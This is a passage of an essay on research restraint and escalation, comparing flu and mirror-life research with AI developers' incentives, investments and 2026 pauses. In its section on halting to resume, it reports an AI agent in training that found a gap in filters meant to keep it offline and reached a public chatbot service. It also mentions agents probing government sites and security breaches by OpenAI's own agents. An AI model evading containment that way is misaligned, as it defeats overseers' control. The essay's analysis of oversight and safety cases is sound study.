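This halt came only after the two teams had done the experiments that caused the argument, so they gave up only the next ones, and their work was not wasted. The researchers made the decision themselves, but while governments were considering restrictions. They said the purpose was to give people time for discussion, and did not suggest that the work might be wrong.

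Some critics, such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, argued that scientists could learn most of what they needed from safer methods, such as studying parts of the virus that can't spread by themselves. Supporters replied that only a whole virus could show whether such a change was possible. The dispute matters because a safer method can hold a scientist's interest only if she thinks it answers her question. Fouchier and Kawaoka had already solved the puzzle, in a sense, and still wanted to continue. If curiosity drove them, they were now curious about how the virus made the change.

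After safety lapses in federal laboratories, the American government suspended funding for some experiments of this kind in October 2014. It lifted the suspension in December 2017, once it had a new review process, and by 2019 it had approved new projects by both teams. This halt lasted longer than the scientists' own, but it also ended with the work resuming. In May 2025 a presidential order again suspended funding for dangerous work of this type until officials had written stricter rules.

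### Mirror life, from 2024

Many of the molecules in living things occur in only one of two mirror-image forms. Chemists can make the other form of some of them. A mirror organism would be a living cell built entirely from these reversed molecules. Some biologists hoped to make one, partly to learn about the origin of life.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognize mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. The bacteria could then spread with little to stop them. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the work. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the 38, had been working toward a mirror cell but changed course after studying the risks.

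This is the closest of these cases to a real renunciation, because the scientists didn't propose to wait for better safeguards and then carry on. But they had less to give up than the flu researchers. They estimated that a mirror cell was at least a decade away and would take a lot of money. They explicitly left room for related work, such as making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala could go on trying to build ordinary synthetic cells.

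Scientists and officials met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where to draw the line in research that could lead to mirror cells. The hardest question is whether to allow the intermediate steps. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, could help chemists manufacture medicines, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell. If researchers take each useful step and plan to stop only before the last one, that step will look small when they reach it, and the completion effect, the pull to finish a nearly complete project, will be at its strongest. No laboratory had announced a mirror cell by late 2026, but this is weak evidence of restraint, because two years earlier such a cell was still at least ten years away.

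### How much the cases can show

In these cases, researchers seem to have given up most where the work was furthest from completion. The flu researchers, who had finished their main experiments, returned to them within a year or so. This is what one would expect if past investment or being close to finishing made it harder to stop.

But the cases differ in too many other ways. The mirror-life scientists thought the danger could be worldwide and permanent, and saw no adequate safeguard. The DNA researchers thought precautions would probably be enough, and the flu researchers believed their work would help prevent a pandemic. A sensible person with nothing invested in these projects might also have given up mirror life and continued the others. The three cases were not matched for danger and benefit, and they are too few to separate these influences.

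The cases described here are also the ones people remember. Many scientists have probably dropped a dangerous idea without telling anyone, and Berg's 1971 decision might have gone unnoticed too if he hadn't later led a campaign for restraint. Other calls for restraint failed. In December 2015, the organizers of an international meeting on gene editing said it would be irresponsible to use the technique to make babies until safety questions were settled and there was broad agreement. Three years later, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison, but it had taken only one team to break the halt. When Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, it carried on without him.

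A better test would compare people within one field who heard the same warning. In 2012, some flu laboratories had unfinished experiments of the disputed kind and others had none. If those with unfinished experiments were slower to support the pause, despite knowing as much about the danger, past investment would be a likelier explanation than it is now. Mirror-life researchers could be compared in the same way, because some have spent years on mirror ribosomes and others have only just started.

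## AI researchers and companies: what they say and what they do

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for research that led to today's artificial intelligence. For years, when people asked how he could work on something dangerous, he paraphrased Oppenheimer's remark about technically sweet problems. AI researchers' accounts are useful because the researchers are still deciding whether to continue, whereas most Manhattan Project physicists explained themselves only after Hiroshima, when they knew how the project had ended.

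### Hinton and the word "sweet"

In 2015 Hinton, who then worked for Google, met the philosopher Nick Bostrom at a conference at the Royal Society in London. Bostrom had written a book about the risks of machines that outthink people. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Hinton told him that political systems would use AI to terrorize people. Bostrom asked Hinton why he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

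Hinton's remark is in some ways better evidence than Oppenheimer's testimony, because he was explaining what he was doing at the time, no board was judging him, and his answer made him look bad. But he thought the danger was far away. He told Bostrom that he expected real AI no sooner than 2070. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, adds that Hinton had long seen his work as part of a project that might succeed a century later, after his death. His remark therefore doesn't show that a sweet problem can outweigh a danger the scientist expects to live to see.

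Hinton's forecast changed while he was still quoting Oppenheimer. He became more uneasy the more he used ChatGPT, and he was astonished when it explained one of his own puns. By the time he left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the risks, he had stopped quoting Oppenheimer. *Sweet Surrender*, NextDraft's commentary on his departure, reports that he instead consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

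In 1951, a design that looked likely to work made the government's advisers at Princeton readier to build the hydrogen bomb, whereas a system that worked better than he expected made Hinton afraid. His reaction is the more consistent one if success is what causes the harm. Still, he built first and argued afterward, the order Oppenheimer described. Leaving was also easier for him than it would be for most researchers, since he was 75 and had sold his three-person company to Google for $44 million ten years earlier.

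The "normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work, is weaker in Hinton's case than in most. When he began working on neural networks, many researchers considered them a waste of time, and he had to convince graduate students that the field wasn't a lost cause. Without him, somebody else might have done it much later. The excuse is much stronger for an engineer at a large AI company today, because hundreds of people could do her job.

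Hinton's later statements are about other people's motives. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026; first published in August 2025) reports his view that short-term profits drive the companies' owners and curiosity drives the researchers. He says researchers start with "little goals," such as getting a computer to recognize objects in images or make convincing videos, rather than with questions about the future of humanity.

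Hinton knew in 2015 that his work might do harm, and went ahead because he wanted to make the discovery. The researchers he describes now have hardly considered the harm, because nothing in their daily work prompts them to. That is closer to what Feynman remembered about Los Alamos, where he and his colleagues stopped thinking. It also needs a different remedy, because a scientist who has weighed the danger can weigh it again when the facts change, but one who spends all day making a video realistic first needs an occasion to think about it.

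In late May 2026 Hinton put more weight on money and rivalry. He told a conference in New York that companies were racing to build the smartest possible AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*). He said that a person with stock options who wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly would "double down and just build a huge computer," while someone interested in humanity's future would make many different bets in the hope of developing AI that cares about people.

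He is less reliable about the industry than about himself. He left it in 2023, gave no numbers, and, like Rotblat, was describing the motives of thousands of people, most of whom he has never met. His explanations also compete with each other. Paying researchers less wouldn't change much if curiosity keeps them at work, but it would if stock options do.

### What other researchers have said and done

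Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the same 2015 conference. He described the company's mission as "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, use it to solve everything else," and hoped AI would help with climate change, disease and poverty. This argument rests on AI's benefits and doesn't depend on fascination with the problem. Even Bostrom told the audience that it would be tragic if people never developed machine intelligence to its full capacity.

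Hassabis's plan, like Oppenheimer's rule, postpones the question of how to use the technology until after the technical success. But DeepMind addressed some of these questions early. When Google bought it, the deal ruled out using its work for espionage or defense, and an ethics board was to oversee the research as it came closer to achieving AI.

The best-known survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2024. In late 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose slower than the current speed, 27% chose the current speed,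 and 38% chose faster.

These figures show that many AI researchers work on something they think could be catastrophic, but they don't show why. A researcher could want AI progress to slow worldwide and still see no point in slowing down alone. Only about one in seven of the people contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more or less likely to reply. The survey is also three years old, which is a long time in this field.

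An older poll shows how much the forecasts have changed. The New Yorker reported in 2015 that the median researcher in a poll by Bostrom gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050. A researcher who joined the field then and shared that view accepted a danger she thought was some 35 years away. Her reason for joining, perhaps curing diseases, may be as good as ever, but the danger now looks closer and easier to picture. In the forward-looking rule, V is the same and H has gone up, so she has as much cause to reconsider as if her reason had lapsed.

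Some researchers have reconsidered. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for their work on neural networks, turned to AI safety after ChatGPT appeared, and in 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to pursue it. He changed the purpose of his work but stayed in his field, as the biologist Kate Adamala did when she stopped working toward a mirror cell. Moving to a neighboring problem lets researchers act on their concerns without giving up work that interests them.

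Employees have also left over the risks. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, writes that OpenAI became more cautious after resignations and warnings from former researchers that spread widely online. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. These researchers could explain themselves to millions of people, whereas Rotblat had to leave Los Alamos in silence, so his example could not influence anyone. It is hard to say how much the researchers influenced OpenAI, because the company was also dealing with security breaches by its own AI agents at the time.

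Departures are a poor measure of researchers' opinions. Journalists report on people who resign in protest, but rarely on those who consider leaving and stay, or who turn down a job offer.

### Money promised in advance

AI development depends on large investments as well as curiosity. Big tech companies had spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure as of July, according to *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026). In October, five companies had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounted for more than $1 trillion of this, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta accounted for more than $800 billion, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle for the rest.

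About $1.3 trillion of the total is for leases that have not begun, some of which run for 30 years. The other $1.9 trillion is for various orders. The total is a rough guide to how committed these companies are to AI, because each reports its commitments differently and some of the money, such as Amazon's payments for content, has nothing to do with data centers. Meta's finance chief also said that the company's investment supports its core business as well as its AI projects.

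The rent on a future lease isn't a sunk cost in the usual sense, because nobody has paid it yet. But if the company can't get out of the lease, it will owe the rent whether or not it uses the building, so the rent cancels out of the comparison, just as money already spent does.

Suppose a data center costs 10 a year in rent and 3 a year to run, and that the AI work done there brings in 5 a year. Before signing, the company should refuse, because the project would lose 8 a year. After signing, it still loses 8 a year if it uses the building (5 − 3 − 10 = −8), but it loses 10 a year if the building stands empty. It is better off by 2 if it carries on:

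5 − 3 = +2

A manager who continues on these terms makes no sunk cost error. Her mistake, if there was one, was to sign.

The answer can reverse if the work harms outsiders. If the expected harm to them is 4 a year, using the building is worth 5 − 3 − 4 = −2, and the company should leave it empty and pay the rent. The lease doesn't change what the company should do about the harm, but it makes the right choice more painful, because a company that had never signed would give up nothing by refusing the work.

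A company can often sublet its building. If another tenant would pay 6 a year, the company should sublet, because it makes only 2 by continuing the project. But a long lease is harder to escape when every company wants to leave at once. If all AI companies cut back because demand collapsed, or because they agreed that the work was too dangerous, the best offer might fall to 1, and the company would then make more by continuing.

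The lease also commits a company to computing in general more than to any particular model. Data centers can run existing products, do scientific calculations or test the safety of AI systems. A developer that halts a dangerous training run can use the machines for other work, so a lease puts less pressure on it to finish than a half-built reactor puts on a utility. However, the dangerous work may still be the most profitable use of the machines.

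At Shoreham and Monju, contracts and outside interests accumulated over decades. AI companies have taken on commitments on this scale while the technology still changes from month to month. The spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning more cash is going out than coming in. The research firm Gartner has warned that much of the investment may never pay off. If Gartner is right, these companies may soon get the kind of bad news that participants received in the classic escalation experiments.

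### What shareholders add

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion in total, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At the end of the day, the company's market value was about $1.75 trillion.

New shareholders create a pressure to continue that differs from the pressure of past investment. They had no part in the founders' decisions, so they have none to defend, and the company doesn't owe them fixed payments as it does for rent. They bought shares because they expected large profits, and the share price falls as soon as investors expect less. If a long pause in development cut Anthropic's value by 5%, shareholders would lose almost $88 billion on paper, more than the whole offering raised. They could object to the pause by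 applying the forward-looking rule to V and C but leaving out H, the harm to outsiders. That harm costs them little unless it leads to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

Employees who own shares also feel this, as do the leaders who have to explain any fall in the share price each quarter. But a share offering can also make stopping easier. A company with tens of billions of dollars in the bank can survive a pause that would ruin one with little cash, and its investors can read about the risk of a pause before they buy. Anthropic was also founded as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public's interests alongside the shareholders', though its behavior when those interests conflict will be better evidence of its priorities.

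### Halting in order to resume

OpenAI has twice halted important work in 2026. In July, a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI's own systems, raised fears that the industry was losing control. OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

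On September 20 an AI agent in training found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run first and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, after 11 days. The general halt may have lasted only about six days, since Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the decision to Friday, September 25, or soon after.

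These pauses are evidence that AI companies can stop. OpenAI gave up valuable time in a race, and says the new security work caused great cost and delay. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Its staff are also supposed to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

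A rule written in advance also seems to have had some effect. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires strong safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. It applied its strictest security rules and kept a significant number of Astra jobs paused until they met the new standard. The framework did not require OpenAI to abandon Astra, and OpenAI did not. By September 11 Astra was on the market, and so many people were using it that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

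A pause to fix safety problems doesn't test whether a company would abandon a project, because the people involved are asking how to make the work safe enough to resume, not whether to end it. OpenAI announced in September that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." That is a sensible condition, but the only ending it provides for is resumption. The halts in DNA and flu research also ended with the work resuming.

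Resuming after a repair can be right, and the formula from the theory section shows when. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of working (p = 0.9), would do 60 of good and 80 of harm if it worked, and costs another 10 to finish. Continuing is worth

0.9 × (60 − 80) − 10 = −28

so the developer should stop. Now suppose a repair costing 5 cuts the harm from 80 to 30. Continuing is then worth

0.9 × (60 − 30) − 15 = +12

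and the developer should make the repair and go on. But if the repair closes one gap among many and the harm only falls to 70, continuing is worth −24, hardly better than before.

Engineers can confirm that they have closed a gap, but it is much harder to know how much the total danger has fallen, especially when the incident happened because an earlier assumption was wrong. OpenAI said its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch attempts that succeeded. Completing a repair can make people feel that they have dealt with the total danger, as Shoreham's managers may have felt about their evacuation plan. OpenAI went further than those managers by having people attack the repaired system before restarting. It has also cut off live internet access in frontier training, which covers gaps that nobody has found yet.

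A developer would better demonstrate a willingness to abandon something by canceling a run for good because the safety evidence was too weak, or by withdrawing a profitable product. The large run on hold in August came closest. OpenAI said it was training smaller models to establish more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as people intend, "before proceeding." If that evidence had been bad, OpenAI's choice to cancel or redesign the run would have helped show how willing it was to abandon a project.

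The companies also reacted differently to the risks. A few days before OpenAI disclosed its August pause, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, so pressure from a share sale alone can't explain the difference. Anthropic may have had better safeguards, or it may have been too sure of them. They had also received different bad news, since the July incident involved OpenAI's systems.

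### Has anyone shown escalation?

AI companies are investing more resources, but escalation also requires bad news, and much of their news is good because demand is strong and the models keep improving. The bad news is about harm and control. In this respect, AI is less like the failing division in Staw's experiment and more like the bomb, because a more capable system can be both a better product and a greater danger.

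Unlike the Los Alamos scientists after Germany's defeat, AI developers still have their stated reasons for the work. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, point to scientific discovery, new businesses, treatments for diseases and national security. They also argue that competition prevents a concentration of power. These reasons remain, though a critic may think the benefits are smaller than the risks. Anyone who attributes the companies' behavior to past investment has to show that they would act differently without it.

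Critics can make their best case without a psychological diagnosis. After each incident, the company repairs the system and resumes. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports Altman's view that pacing AI does not mean stopping innovation. The November post proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people, but the limits can loosen as confidence in safety grows. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the post doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a comment on the post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

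On this view, no possible event seems to count as a reason to stop. Medical benefits, economic growth, national security and the behavior of rivals all support continuing, and if one of these arguments fails, the others remain. As with Monju, a project with a justification for every situation may not depend on any of its justifications. The critics can add that the people who judge the risks would lose money if the work stopped, and that the expected harm would fall largely on people who have no say in the decision.

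In September, President Trump rejected "putting on brakes" because the United States was leading China by a lot and meant to keep it that way. A large lead would normally give a country more room to slow down. If a country treats both being behind and being ahead as reasons to hurry, its rival's position can't be what decides its pace.

Developers can reply that having several good reasons is not a sign of bad faith. If AI could prevent a great many deaths from disease, each year of delay would also cause deaths, though nobody could name the victims. The developers have found dangerous behavior, disclosed it and accepted delays to deal with it. They also need advanced models for safety work, and OpenAI expects AI to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other AI. Gordon Dean's hydrogen bomb program had only discouraging results for more than a year before it succeeded,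 so incidents during development are weak evidence that a technology will fail or can never be made safe.

The developers' most serious argument is that one company can't achieve much by stopping alone. Suppose two companies each earn 10 from a year of work and together cause 32 of expected harm. If one stops, most of its customers and staff move to the other, so it gives up 10 and prevents only 4 of the harm. If both stop, they give up 20 and prevent all 32. On these figures, neither would be right to stop alone, but both should want an agreement to stop together.

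A leader who sincerely believes that rivals are the obstacle, and doesn't just find the argument convenient, should work hard for a joint limit and accept checks on her own company. There is some evidence of this. Altman raised a joint pause with his staff, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier," and Altman has supported independent auditors. The November post goes further, stating that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future. But a call for shared rules commits a company to little until someone sets a numerical limit, and a company that expects its rivals to refuse can make one at little risk.

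The analogy with Los Alamos therefore partly holds. AI research involves the curiosity Hinton described, a danger that grows with technical success, and commitments that make it hard to stop. But there was no single clear moment when the original reason for the work lapsed, and the argument over its risks has been public all along. Researchers could look for escalation more directly by asking people inside and outside these companies to judge the same safety evidence, without saying which company it came from. If staff with years of work and unvested shares saw less danger than equally expert people with neither, that would be evidence of bias, though it wouldn't show whether the work or the money had caused it.

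### Questions for someone deciding whether to stay

A researcher can't run that experiment on herself, but she can ask whether she would accept her present job if it were offered to her today, given her present skills and everything she now knows about the project. The same question misleads when people ask it about a half-finished project, but it works for a job because someone else with her skills could take hers tomorrow. It leaves out the years she has put in, the arguments she has won, and her wish to have been right.

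She can compare her answer with the reason she gave when she joined, ideally in a letter or email from the time. Someone who joined DeepMind because the sale to Google had ruled out military work would want to check whether that was still true. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to use AI for weapons. The comparison would help her notice the change, even if she then decided it was justified.

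The question can't reveal whether someone is drawn to the project by fascination with the problem. Hinton in 2015 and many of the Los Alamos physicists in 1945 would probably have been glad to join. A person who finds the problem technically sweet also needs to ask whether she would still want the project to go ahead if other people elsewhere were going to solve it.

She should also ask who gains from her staying. Suppose she will receive $1 million in shares if she works for two more years. This is a future benefit, not a sunk cost, so it is a fair reason for her to prefer the job. But it does nothing for the people the project might hurt. She can list her own gains separately, including pay, friends and the pleasure of the work, and see whether the case for the project still holds without them.

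It also matters who would replace her, but people often consider this for only the good or only the harm. Suppose her team's work will do 100 units of good and 130 of harm, and 95% of each would happen without her. Her share is then 5 units of good and 6.5 of harm. If she discounts the harm because it would happen anyway, she has to discount the good too. Someone working on safety may make a larger difference than this if her replacement would be less careful or the company wouldn't hire one.

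Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. These people know the systems well, but all of them belong to the company or its board, so leaders need to ask who else could judge. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue a hazardous project, but it leaves open who decides whether the proof is good enough.

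An outside judge needs access to the evidence and no stake in the answer, a combination that is hard to find in a field where most experts work for the companies or hope to. Moving a decision to someone new doesn't reliably help if she already shares the founders' view of the project. The judge should therefore study the evidence before meeting the team and write down her view before hearing theirs. The leaders should also say beforehand what they will do if her answer is no, because after a successful test they will find it much easier to think of reasons she is wrong.
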